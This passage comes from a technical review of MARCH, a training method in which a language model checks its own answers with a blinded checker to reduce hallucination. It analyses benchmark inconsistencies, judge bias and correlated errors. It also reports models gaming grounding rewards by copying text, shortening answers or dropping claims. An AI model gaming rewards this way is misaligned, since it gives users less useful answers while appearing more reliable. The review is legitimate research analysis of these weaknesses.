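UnifiedPlayers trains three models, while MARCH trains one. Sharing weights means that training a second role adds little time. On the general data, Li and colleagues' run took roughly eight hours, and updating on the checker's text as well as the solver's added 13.7 minutes, or about 3%. The solver-only version already has to run the proposer and checker to get its reward, so the 13.7 minutes cover only the extra learning step.

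Separate models needn't cost much more. Feng and colleagues moved idle models off the GPUs, so that both arrangements ran on the same number of chips. Their results with a baseline for each role were:

| Task and model | Accuracy, shared (%) | Accuracy, separate (%) | Hours, shared | Hours, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 59.0 | 61.1 | 35 | 38 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 62.3 | 60.7 | 37 | 42 |
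| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 36.9 | 12 | 13 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.5 | 43.8 | 25 | 26 |

Separate models took 4% to 14% longer and scored higher in three cases out of four. The pattern is weak, and results from other work conflict. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Feng and colleagues' 8-billion-weight team scored 54.8% with shared weights and 44.6% with separate weights. They also quote results from *Stronger-MAS* (2025), where a team of the same size scored 50.0% with shared weights and 57.0% with separate weights.

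Apart from cost, the main argument for sharing one model across roles is that practice in one role may improve another. A model that learns to find evidence as a checker might also read more carefully as a solver. In *IterSynth* (2026), one shared model beat two separate ones by 3.5 points on average, which the paper credits to this kind of transfer. But that experiment used worked examples instead of reinforcement learning, and it trained each separate model only on its own role's examples, so the shared model also had more training data.

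*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) suggests that whether roles should share weights depends on the length of training. It compared shared and separate sets of added weights for a searcher and an answer writer. The shared version learned slightly faster at first, but the separate versions overtook it and the gap kept growing, which the paper attributes to less interference between the two jobs. MARCH's training runs are short, so they may end while sharing still helps, although nobody has tested this. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a software framework, also allows a compromise in which related roles share a model while others have their own.

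None of these comparisons measures how often the solver and checker make the same mistake, which matters most for MARCH. Feng and colleagues' teams learn from an answer key, so a team gets zero if both roles accept a wrong answer, whereas in MARCH the same shared mistake earns the top reward. Separate weights don't rule out such mistakes, because models that start from the same base, as in UnifiedPlayers, begin with the same gaps in knowledge. Equal accuracy for shared and separate weights under an answer key is therefore little evidence of which arrangement is safer without one.

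## How much does training with a blinded checker reduce hallucination?

In tests by Li and colleagues, MARCH raised the share of answers that agreed with their source documents from about 55% to 75%. That is a large gain for a small model, but its true size is hard to determine. The untrained model scores much better on a public leaderboard than in their tests, and they didn't measure how much hallucination more ordinary training would have removed.

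The main evidence comes from two test sets, RAGTruth and FaithBench. RAGTruth has three tasks: summarizing a text, answering a question from passages, and turning structured data about a local business into prose (data-to-text). FaithBench contains only summaries. A large language model, Qwen3-235B, judges whether each output is consistent with its source, and the score is the percentage of outputs judged consistent.

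Li and colleagues copied other models' scores from a Vectara leaderboard, the *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025). The leaderboard also lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they trained, with far higher scores than they report. The table below converts Vectara's hallucination rates into pass rates.

| Model | RAGTruth summaries (%) | RAGTruth data-to-text (%) | RAGTruth questions (%) | FaithBench summaries (%) | Average (%) |
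|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, per Li and colleagues | 71.3 | 48.7 | 63.3 | 37.5 | 55.2 |
| Untrained, per Vectara | 87.3 | 48.7 | 87.8 | 55.6 | 69.8 |
| MARCH, biomedical training | 86.7 | 72.7 | 83.5 | 56.9 | 74.9 |
| MARCH, general training | 92.7 | 72.0 | 83.5 | 52.8 | 75.2 |

The average gain is about 20 points over Li and colleagues' own starting point, but about 5 points over Vectara's. That 5-point gain comes entirely from data-to-text. The trained models do no better than Vectara's untrained one on the other three tasks taken together.

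The two teams probably tested under different conditions. Vectara used another judge, o3-mini-high, and showed it human annotations of other models' responses to the same item. A second table in Li and colleagues' paper also gives the untrained model's data-to-text score as 28.67% instead of 48.67%. If 28.67% is their own measurement and 48.67% came from the leaderboard, their scores for the untrained model are 16 to 24 points below Vectara's on every task, as they would be with a stricter judge, and the average gain under their judge is about 25 points. But their set-up may also have lowered the untrained model's scores through a problem that training then fixed, such as an awkward output format. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

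If Li and colleagues' judge is stricter than the leaderboard's, MARCH's scores shouldn't be ranked with the leaderboard's, and MARCH may belong higher than its scores suggest. However, the comparison makes MARCH look better than it would against stronger models, because the seven entries Li and colleagues chose hold places 32 to 39 out of 46 on the July 2025 leaderboard. If its scores are taken at face value, the general version of MARCH passes about 78% of all items, which would put it 31st. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 94%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, passed 85%.

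The test sets are also small, with 139 or 150 items for each RAGTruth task and 72 for FaithBench. The 4-point difference between the two versions of MARCH on FaithBench amounts to three summaries.

### Longer documents and judging other answers

FACTS Grounding tests whether a response is fully supported by a supplied document, in fields such as medicine, finance and law. Li and colleagues report that the model scored 57.09% before training, 85.23% after biomedical training and 80.12% after general training. Both trained scores are close to those they list for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (82.93%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (86.60%), and above GPT-4o's 79.20%. Qwen3-235B, which served as their judge, scores only 68.50% on the same list. That is some reason to doubt its judgments, although writing a grounded answer and recognizing one are different skills.

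A more detailed breakdown in the same paper gives lower scores for the full method, 81.51% after biomedical training and 76.63% after general training. It also lists 80.12%, but for a run that updated only the solver's text. With the lower scores, the gains on this benchmark are still around 20 to 24 points, but the general version no longer beats GPT-4o.

In ContextualJudgeBench, a model chooses the better of two responses to the same material. Under the standard protocol, it sees each pair in both orders and gets credit only if it chooses correctly both times, so guessing scores about 25%. Llama scored 29.7% before training, slightly above chance. It reached 52.3% with biomedical training and 51.6% with general training, close to the 51.9% scored by the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

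This benchmark is the closest of any to the checker's job, but the model reads both responses and isn't blinded. Li and colleagues describe the gains as particularly pronounced on faithfulness and completeness, but in their figures the gains on conciseness are larger. After general training, accuracy at choosing the more concise answer rose by 36.7 points, compared with 17.8 for choosing the more faithful one, so part of the improvement on this benchmark has little to do with catching false claims. DeepSeek-R1 was still better at choosing the more faithful answer, with 72.0% accuracy against the trained model's 52.6%.

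### What does training the checker add?

The solver-only version of MARCH still uses the checker's answers to set the reward. Comparing it with the full method therefore shows the benefit of training on the checker's text, but not the benefit of having a checker.

Li and colleagues compared the two versions on grounding (the average of the three RAGTruth tasks and FACTS Grounding) and on multi-hop questions. A multi-hop question, such as where the director of a particular film was born, requires a reader to combine facts from several passages. The multi-hop tests use 500 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The table also includes preference training, in which a separate reward model scores each answer by how helpful and harmless it seems.

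| Training | Grounding, biomedical data (%) | Grounding, general data (%) | Multi-hop, biomedical data (%) | Multi-hop, general data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 55.1 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| MARCH, solver only | 72.4 | 79.6 | 29.2 | 31.6 |
| MARCH, solver and checker | 76.6 | 78.8 | 35.7 | 37.8 |
| Preference training | not reported | not reported | 44.7 | 48.7 |
| Preference training and MARCH, solver only | not reported | not reported | 48.3 | 51.7 |
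| Preference training and MARCH, solver and checker | not reported | not reported | 49.6 | 53.6 |

The grounding averages in this table are calculated from the individual benchmark scores, because the paper's summary figures don't always match those scores. For general training, Li and colleagues report averages of 79.55 for the solver-only version and 79.59 for the full method, which would be a tie, but the full method's individual scores average 78.84, slightly below the solver-only version. The paper also gives the same multi-hop result as 22.53 in one place and 29.20 in two others.

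With general data, updating the checker did not improve grounding. It changed the outcome for one RAGTruth summary out of 150, left the other two RAGTruth scores unchanged, and lowered the FACTS Grounding score by 3.5 points. With biomedical data, updating the checker raised grounding by about 4 points. In both cases, most of the improvement over the untrained model came from rewarding the solver for passing the quiz.

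Multi-hop accuracy rose by more than 6 points with either dataset. Li and colleagues credit the checker's auditing with keeping the model from drifting away from the facts. A simpler explanation is that practice in one role improves performance in another because the roles share weights. The checker's job is to find short answers in a set of documents, which is almost exactly what a multi-hop test requires.

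Results on another model, Qwen3-8B, are consistent with this account. Its average over all seven scores rose from 56.84% to 67.90% with general training and to 68.11% with biomedical training. Grounding improved by about 16 points, but multi-hop accuracy, which was already 67.3%, improved by only about 4.5 points. Li and colleagues don't report a solver-only run for Qwen, so the checker's share of these gains is unknown.

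### Preference training did more for multi-hop questions

Preference training alone beat the full version of MARCH on multi-hop questions by 9 points with biomedical data and 11 points with general data. Preference training more than doubled the untrained model's score, even though its reward model wasn't tuned for staying close to documents. This suggests that much of the untrained model's low score had a cause other than straying from the documents, perhaps failing to commit to a complete answer in a usable form. A gain on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model hallucinates less.

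Adding MARCH to preference training still helped, by about 5 points with either dataset. Most of that gain came from updating the solver. Updating the checker contributed only 1.3 and 1.9 points, which could be chance with 1,500 questions. It had a larger effect when the prompt included ten worked examples, raising accuracy from 49.67% to 61.27% with biomedical data and by 5.3 points with general data.

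The combination of preference training, MARCH and worked examples compares best with GPT-4o. It scored 73.6% on HotpotQA, while GPT-4o scored 66.4% using a method that alternates between retrieval and reasoning. With that method, GPT-4o scored higher on the other two datasets. Li and colleagues took GPT-4o's scores from another paper and gave their own model the passages that belong to each question, so the two systems may not have read the same documents.

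The empty cells in the table are a bigger problem. Nobody has published grounding scores for the preference-trained model, so we don't know whether ordinary training would have removed as many false claims as MARCH did. Li and colleagues had already trained that model, so filling the cells would only require running the existing tests on it.

### Judges, votes and selected checkpoints

Every score for MARCH depends on the verdicts of a language model, which can be unreliable. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested how well recent models detect hallucinations. On one English test set, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 71.3%. Qwen3-235B, the judge in Li and colleagues' tests, had an easier task because it could consult reference material, but they acknowledge that its verdicts may favor certain writing styles. Random errors would tend to shrink the measured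 gain, but a bias toward a style that training encourages would inflate it.

The scoring also uses a majority vote over the judge's ratings of eight answers that the model writes for each item. If all items were equally hard and training raised the chance of a consistent answer from 50% to 70%, the chance that at least five of eight answers pass would rise from 36% to 81%, making the improvement look more than twice as large. Real items vary in difficulty, which weakens the effect. But a user normally receives one answer, and a majority pass doesn't show how often that answer would be wrong.

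Li and colleagues also used the test results to choose which model to report. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) every 20 steps, which gives about 7 candidates for biomedical training and 14 for general training, and reported the one with the best average over the evaluation benchmarks. If the candidates' averages differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 14 would be about 2.5 points above a typical one. The untrained model's score isn't raised in this way. An effect of this size can't explain a 20-point gain, but it could easily explain the smaller differences between versions of MARCH.

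The same caution applies because the paper's tables are inconsistent. After biomedical training, the full method scores 72.67% on data-to-text in one table and 58.67% in another. The figures may come from different runs or checkpoints, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Overlap between the training and test datasets, another possible flaw, matters less. The general version's training queries come from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which are also two of the three multi-hop tests, so it could have an advantage. However, the biomedical version, which trained on neither dataset, scored only 1.8 points lower on MuSiQue and 3.2 points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

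### Saying less also raises the score

A response fails these grounding tests if the judge finds any unsupported claim in it, so a model can improve its score by making fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 97% chance of being supported, a response with ten claims passes about 74% of the time, and one with five claims passes about 86% of the time, even though its claims are no more reliable.

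Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) saw this happen with a related reward in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to maximize the share of its sentences that a checking model finds supported by the passages. That share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the proportion of words copied verbatim from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. The answers also became less useful, with exact matches to the expected facts falling from 45.5% to 27.6%. Adding a drift penalty held copying near its starting level, but the model then refused to answer 14.7% of questions, up from 6.1%.

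Copying works because copied sentences are rarely wrong. According to human labels on RAGTruth responses, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote in their own words were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones.

MARCH's reward checks figures instead of sentences, but a model could exploit it with the same shortcuts. The model can safely match the checker by copying a figure along with its sentence, and leaving the figure out is even safer. Li and colleagues found that the number of questions per answer fell during training unless the prompt set a minimum, but they don't report how long the answers were or how much of the text was copied. The rise in multi-hop accuracy is evidence that the model didn't collapse into refusals, but those questions need answers of only a few words, so a model could do well on them while writing much less informative summaries.

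Pham and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by reporting the error rate among sentences that the model wrote itself, the number of those sentences that the passages support, the length of the answer, and the rates of copying and refusal. They measured these for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen, and their test sets included RAGTruth, so the same measurements could be applied to MARCH's outputs.

Li and colleagues have released their code, but no independent replication of MARCH seems to have appeared. They compare it with models from 2024 and 2025, so its favourable rankings are relative to older systems.

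## Is hiding the answer from the checker what makes the difference?

Li and colleagues attribute much of MARCH's success to hiding the solver's answer from the checker. They argue that a checker tends to endorse an answer it can see, and that withholding the answer "breaks the cycle of self-confirmation bias". Their experiments don't test this, because the checker works without the solver's answer in every version. Their ablations, which change one part of the method and train again, vary the reward, the roles that learn, the base model and the minimum number of questions.

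MARCH has to hide the answer from the checker because of how its reward works, whether or not seeing the answer causes bias. A checker that could see the solver's figures could earn the shared reward by copying them, and training would reinforce the copying. It is still an open question whether a checker with no incentive to copy judges better when it can't see the answer.

A fairly small experiment could test this without any training. It would need a few hundred answers in which people have marked the wrong figures, along with the source documents and the proposer's questions. A researcher would run the same frozen checker twice, once with MARCH's usual prompt and once with the solver's figures added, and count the false passes and the wrongly rejected claims. The researcher would then repeat both runs with a checker from another model family. If seeing the figures biases a checker, false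 passes should rise whenever the figures are visible. If errors get through because the solver and checker have the same weaknesses, the same-model checker should pass many errors even when the figures are hidden, and the other model should pass fewer. A follow-up could train one solver against each frozen checker and compare the solvers on grounding tests.

No such comparison seems to exist for MARCH, so the evidence has to come from other systems.

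### The closest direct test

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) ran the closest experiment to this one three years before MARCH, in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They had Meta's Llama 65B draft an answer, write questions to test the draft, answer those questions and then revise the draft. The model had no documents and relied on what it had learned in training.

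In the joint version, a single prompt that includes the draft produces both the questions and the replies. In the two-step version, the replies come from a separate prompt that contains the questions but not the draft. MARCH's checker works the same way, except that it is also given the documents. The factored version also hides the draft, and gives each question its own prompt.

| Version | Draft visible during checking | People born in a given city (precision) | Wikipedia category lists (precision) | Short factual questions (F1) | Biographies (factual score) |
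|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | – | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | Yes | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | No | 0.36 | 0.21 | not reported | not reported |
| Factored | No | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |

Precision is the share of listed items that are correct, and F1 combines precision with the share of correct items found. Hiding the draft helped on all four tasks, but a good part of the improvement came from checking even with the draft visible. For biographies, checking with the draft visible raised the score by 4.9 points, and hiding the draft added another 2.9. A further version explicitly compared each reply with the draft, which added 7.7 points, more than hiding the draft did, and brought the score to 71.4. The model has to see both texts to make this comparison. MARCH uses ordinary code for the comparison.

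The method worked partly because the model knew the right answer in many of the cases where it made an error. Only about 17% of the names in its original lists of people were correct, but when asked separate questions about those names, such as where each person was born, it answered about 70% correctly. A blinded check is well suited to catching this kind of mistake.

The wording of the questions also seems to matter. A yes/no question like "Was she born in Boston?" gives away the draft's claim, which an open question like "Where was she born?" avoids. On the category lists, the factored version scored 0.19 with yes/no questions and 0.22 with open ones. In the joint version, where the draft was visible anyway, both kinds scored 0.15. This fits the worry that MARCH's questions can leak the solver's framing.

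These results are weaker evidence than they appear, though. The two list tasks have only 56 and 55 test questions. On the category lists, the two-step version's reported counts of right and wrong items imply a precision of 0.49, not the reported 0.21, so at least one of the reported figures is wrong. The joint version also writes its questions and replies in one pass, so it differs from the two-step version in more than whether the draft is visible. Llama 65B is an old model without instruction training, and may have been more prone to repeating its own text than current models are.

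### A fresh session still shows the answer

Some of the benefit of separating the roles may come from starting a new conversation, even if the checker can still read everything the solver wrote. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to fix software bugs and then rate the fixes from 0 to 10. When a fix appeared in a new conversation, as if a user had supplied it, the chance that a working fix outscored a broken one was 0.99. That chance fell to 0.92 when the model rated the fix in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in one reply. The model could read the code in every case, so moving it to a new conversation was enough to remove this bias.

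Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found a much smaller effect. Song used 900 sessions to compare ten ways of reviewing 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Claude's F1 score was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the work, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Song's earlier report, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), had found a significant advantage for the fresh session, but that test used only the first of three runs.

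Adding a different model appeared to help more. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. This may be because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer, not because the two models differ. On the 29 pieces of work where the mixed pair could be compared with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 57% of the errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52%, which isn't a significant difference either.

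Two fresh Claude sessions had 52% of their findings in common, on average, while a fresh session and a same-session review had 60%. So changing the session didn't noticeably change which errors Claude found. The overlap between Claude's and GPT-5.4's reviews was lower, at 46%.

Song's data have serious problems, most of which Song points out. No raw output survives from the same-model sessions. In one same-session run, 92% of the error descriptions appear word for word in the script that created the result files, so Song excluded that run. Song also excluded 14 failed sessions. The 56.7% and 42.7% figures both use a Claude run that found 56 errors, while the other two runs found 37 and 29. An automatic matcher decided which findings counted, and nobody audited it by hand. It relied partly on Korean keywords, although 20 of the 30 reviews in that Claude run were in English. The fresh session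 also lacked the original request, so it differed from the same-session review in two ways.

Even with clean data, the study wouldn't test blinding, because every reviewer could read the work under review.

### Fresh critics for mathematical proofs

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.5-Pro both to write a mathematical proof and to act as a critic that reviews each version. The critic remembers previous rounds, but the system resets it every three rounds. If this critic accepts a proof, a new critic with no history must accept it too.

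The system attempted ten research problems in the FirstProof challenge. On problem P10, the critic that had seen earlier rounds accepted the proof seven times, and each time a fresh critic rejected it. Human referees later judged the final proof incomplete, so the fresh critics were right to reject it. The first critic may have given the author too much credit for responding to its objections.

This is only one problem, and the system's critics made mistakes elsewhere. On P8, a critic accepted a proof that relied on an unsupported claim, and the referees rejected it. On P3, the critic rejected every version, although the referees considered the final proof correct, subject to minor revisions.

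In early versions of the proof-writing system described in *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) used the same model to write and check proofs in separate calls. The checker couldn't see the earlier conversation but still often missed subtle flaws. An and colleagues attribute this to the two calls having the same reasoning tendencies, but they don't give an error rate for these versions.

An and colleagues' later checker sees the problem and the finished proof, but not the notes or failed attempts behind it. It also runs a series of narrower checks on citations, changes to the problem statement and individual steps. With GPT-5.5 as both prover and checker, it accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and human experts agreed with all 17. So a model can check its own proofs well, at least when the procedure is strict. With only 17 acceptances, though, the share of bad proofs among those accepted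 could be as high as about 16%. An and colleagues changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from hiding the prover's reasoning.

### Mistakes that both roles make

Blinding does nothing about an error that the checker would make by itself. Suppose that the solver gets 100 of every 1,000 claims wrong. The share of all claims that are wrong and still pass is then

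false passes = solver's error rate × chance that the checker is also wrong × chance that they agree

If the checker's errors are independent of the solver's and it is wrong 10% of the time, it gets 10 of those 100 claims wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer as the solver on 60% of these, 6 false claims pass, or 0.6% of all claims. If the errors are instead correlated, so that the checker is wrong on 50 of the 100, then 30 false claims pass at the same 60% agreement, or 3% of all claims. That is five times as many, even though the checker is blinded in both cases.

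The checker's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the difference, because a checker that is wrong on 10% of all claims could produce either result, depending on which claims it gets wrong. The correlated pair would agree more often (on 88% of claims, compared with 81.6% for the independent pair), so it would seem more reliable to anyone who saw only the agreement rate.

The 60% figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second collection of 349 models, where many of the questions had ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors,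 even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

These percentages don't transfer directly to MARCH. A numerical question has far more than three possible wrong answers, so two random errors would rarely match. But if the solver and checker misread a table in the same way, they will report the same number. They are also the same model, and the models that Jin and colleagues tested usually repeated their own errors even when those errors were hidden from them.

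Kim and colleagues also ran a test that closely resembled a blinded check. They used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The grader had answered the questions without seeing the other models' answers, so those answers couldn't have influenced it. It still overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked shared errors as correct. The overestimate was often largest for models from the grader's own company or model family.

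### Why more votes don't solve this

Taking a majority over several replies from MARCH's checker removes only random errors. Suppose the correlated checker in the example has two sources of error. On 40 of the solver's 100 wrong claims, it misreads the document the same way every time. On the other 60, it errs at random one time in six, which adds 10 errors on average, for the total of 50. The table keeps the agreement rate at 60% and shows false passes as a share of all claims.

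| Checker's errors | One reply | Majority of three | Very many replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.6% | 0.17% | 0% |
| Correlated | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.4% |

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. Let S stand for everything the voters have in common, such as their training data, and let p(S) be the chance that one voter is right given S. If the voters are otherwise independent, then as their number grows,

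chance that the majority is wrong → chance that p(S) is below ½

In the example, p(S) is zero on 40% of the solver's wrong claims, so adding votes cannot bring the checker's error rate on wrong claims below 40%.

Voting can even make a checker worse. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tests how well models check individual steps of mathematical solutions. When the solutions had been altered, majority voting cut GPT-OSS 20B's score on one measure from 76.3% to 32.0%. The paper's explanation is that voting reinforces a wrong rule if the model applies it consistently.

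Using different models for the votes helps, but less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine model judges. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of the items, or about 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 answered 98.4% of the questions correctly, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

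Using different models worked better in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), where four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems. On 198 difficult science questions, they were unanimously wrong six times. The paper sets two of these cases aside and traces the other four to shared conventions or shortcuts. In one, all four models made the same mistake in setting up a physics problem and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

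### What a blinded checker gives up

A checker that sees only the question can't find the faulty step in a solver's argument. Suppose a solver adds up a company's quarterly sales and makes a mistake in the third line. A checker that reads the working can point to that line. A blinded checker has to find the four figures and add them up itself, and if its total differs from the solver's, the mismatch doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

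The problem is worse for proofs, because the question already states the conclusion and the checker has no separate answer to compare. A blinded checker would have to write its own proof, and failing to find one wouldn't show that the solver's proof was wrong. That is why the critics in ProofCouncil and QED read the proof.

Seeing the reasoning can also reduce how much a checker needs to know. *Trust but Verify: Prover-Verifier Deliberation for Selective LLM Prediction* (2026) describes a checker that questions a solver about its answer. By asking how one step follows from another, the checker can catch an invalid inference without knowing the right answer. It does less well when the solver starts from a confident but false belief, because it then needs independent knowledge of the facts. MARCH mostly targets factual errors of that kind, and its checker can consult documents, so it loses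 less by not seeing the solver's output than a proof checker would.

Blinding also gives up any advantage from checking being easier than solving. Substituting a proposed solution into an equation, for example, may be much quicker than finding one. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) assumes, without proving it, that language models benefit from this asymmetry. Blinding loses little on MARCH's questions, since looking up a figure is about as easy as confirming one. But on a hard calculation, a blinded checker can only approve answers it could have produced itself. Kim and colleagues saw this effect in their grading test, where the grader underestimated every model more accurate than itself.

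### A stronger checker can see the answers and still help

If visible answers always misled a checker, showing it several candidate solutions should be a poor way to choose among them. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*. A small solver with 4 to 12 billion weights wrote four solutions to each problem. If the answers disagreed, a checker read one solution for each distinct answer, without knowing how often each answer had appeared, and judged which were sound. The baseline was a majority vote over the four solutions.

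| Checker | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH-500 (competition problems) | JEEBench (entrance-exam problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| The solver itself | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |

The figures are changes in accuracy in percentage points. Both checkers had the same prompt and candidate solutions, so the choice of checker alone turned a loss into a gain, though the loss on JEEBench could be due to chance. The stronger checker produced larger gains (5.6, 9.6 and 12.7 points) when Agrawal and colleagues let it reason freely instead of filling in their structured form.

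They also calculated how reliable a checker must be to justify overruling a majority vote. On their development problems, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time (odds of about 3.5 to 1), and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time (about 0.11 to 1). To justify choosing the answer with one vote, the checker's verdict must therefore be about 32 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one. On GSM8K, gpt-oss-120b was 47.5 times as likely to call a right answer "sound" as a wrong one. The solver was only 1.6 times as likely to do so, which is too low to justify overruling any majority.

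In 83% of the 41 calls that Agrawal and colleagues examined, the solver discussed the condition that made its solution wrong and then approved the solution anyway. This suggests that attention to the wrong details wasn't the main problem. In one case, the solver correctly quoted a rule that a girl is paid for mowing a lawn only after the first four times, then approved a formula that paid her for every time. It may have been biased by seeing its solution, or it may have misunderstood the rule both when solving and when checking. Hiding the solution would help only with the bias.

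Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern across many models. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. The researchers suggest that recent models gain little from checking themselves because they already check their work while solving. Qwen3 used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

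Agrawal and colleagues can't say whether their checker helped because it was stronger or because it was different, since gpt-oss-120b is much larger than the solvers and comes from another developer. It had also helped to select the altered problems that made up half of each test set, although accuracy still rose by 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points on the unaltered ones. They didn't measure how well gpt-oss-120b solved the unaltered problems without seeing any candidate solutions. Comparing that blinded check with the original one would have shown whether seeing the solver's work helped or hurt.

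MARCH can't use a stronger checker in its current form because all its roles share one set of weights. The checker's advantage has to come from its easier task, which is answering short questions using documents that the solver also has.

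## What does a reward for agreement encourage?

Li and colleagues call MARCH's score, 0 if every figure matches and −1 otherwise, the zero-tolerance reward. They also tried an error-rate reward, which is proportional:

error-rate reward = −(number of mismatches) / (number of claims)

If one figure in ten fails to match, the error-rate reward is −0.1 and the zero-tolerance reward is −1. The zero-tolerance reward is also −1 when all ten fail, so it can't distinguish a nearly correct answer from an entirely wrong one. Li and colleagues accept this because they believe one hallucinated claim spoils the whole answer.

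Zero tolerance did better in their tests. The table shows accuracy after training on the general data. As before, the grounding averages come from the individual benchmark scores.

| Roles that learn | Reward | Grounding (%) | Multi-hop (%) | All seven benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver only | Error-rate | 69.03 | 29.13 | 51.93 |
| Solver only | Zero-tolerance | 79.55 | 31.60 | 59.00 |
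| Solver and checker | Error-rate | 75.81 | 28.33 | 55.46 |
| Solver and checker | Zero-tolerance | 78.84 | 37.80 | 61.25 |

The overall gain is 6 to 7 points whether only the solver learns or both roles do. Most of the gain is in grounding when only the solver learns, but when both learn, grounding improves by just 3 points and multi-hop accuracy by more than 9. Multi-hop accuracy is weaker evidence about hallucination than grounding is.

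The solver can raise its error-rate reward without correcting a mistake by adding figures that are easy to copy. An answer with one mismatch in four claims scores −0.25, and adding six such figures raises the score to −0.1. Zero tolerance closes this loophole, because extra figures can never help, but it opens another one.

### Fewer claims, fewer chances to fail

Like the grounding tests, the zero-tolerance reward favours answers with fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with five claims passes in full 77% of the time and one with twenty claims 36% of the time, while the error-rate reward averages −0.05 for both. This pressure is partly useful, because the figure most worth dropping is often one that the solver made up. But it applies equally to a true figure that is hard to find in a long document.

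Taken literally, the formula gives the top reward even to an answer with no figures, because there are no mismatched pairs of figures. The paper describes no exception for this case.

Li and colleagues foresaw the problem, and the falling number of questions in their training runs is a sign of it. On the biomedical data, the number fell more steeply when the checker was also learning. They suggest that rewarding the checker makes the consistency requirement stricter, which gives the proposer more reason to omit risky claims. However, any such habit has to reach the proposer through the shared weights. One possible route is that passing rounds tend to have fewer questions, so the checker practices writing short lists, and this habit carries over to the lists the proposer writes.

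Li and colleagues responded by telling the proposer to write at least three questions. This made the number of questions much steadier, and they conclude that the drive for accuracy needn't reduce the amount of information in the answer. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the number of questions can fall either when the proposer skips figures in the answer or when the solver stops writing them. The minimum directly affects only the proposer. If the solver writes "most patients" where it used to write "78% of patients", the proposer can still reach three questions by asking about a date or a sample size.

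Even a steady count is weak evidence of coverage. The quiz on the answer about parkinsonism in Guadeloupe had five questions but didn't test four of the answer's seven features. To find out whether the answers kept their content, someone would have to list the important facts in the documents and count how many the answers contain before and after training.

Other all-or-nothing rewards have the same problem. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes one that is 1 if retrieved evidence doesn't contradict the answer and 0 if it does. This is meant to let a model say "I do not know", but an empty answer also earns 1 because it contradicts nothing. The method therefore relies on a drift penalty to keep the model giving the correct answers it already knew, whereas MARCH's drift penalty is weak.

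### Why would −1 and 0 work better than 0 and 1?

Li and colleagues also tried a version of zero tolerance that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. After biomedical training of both roles, the average score was 59.06% with the −1/0 reward and 50.42% with the 0/1 reward. When only the solver learned, the scores were 53.87% and 49.38%, respectively.

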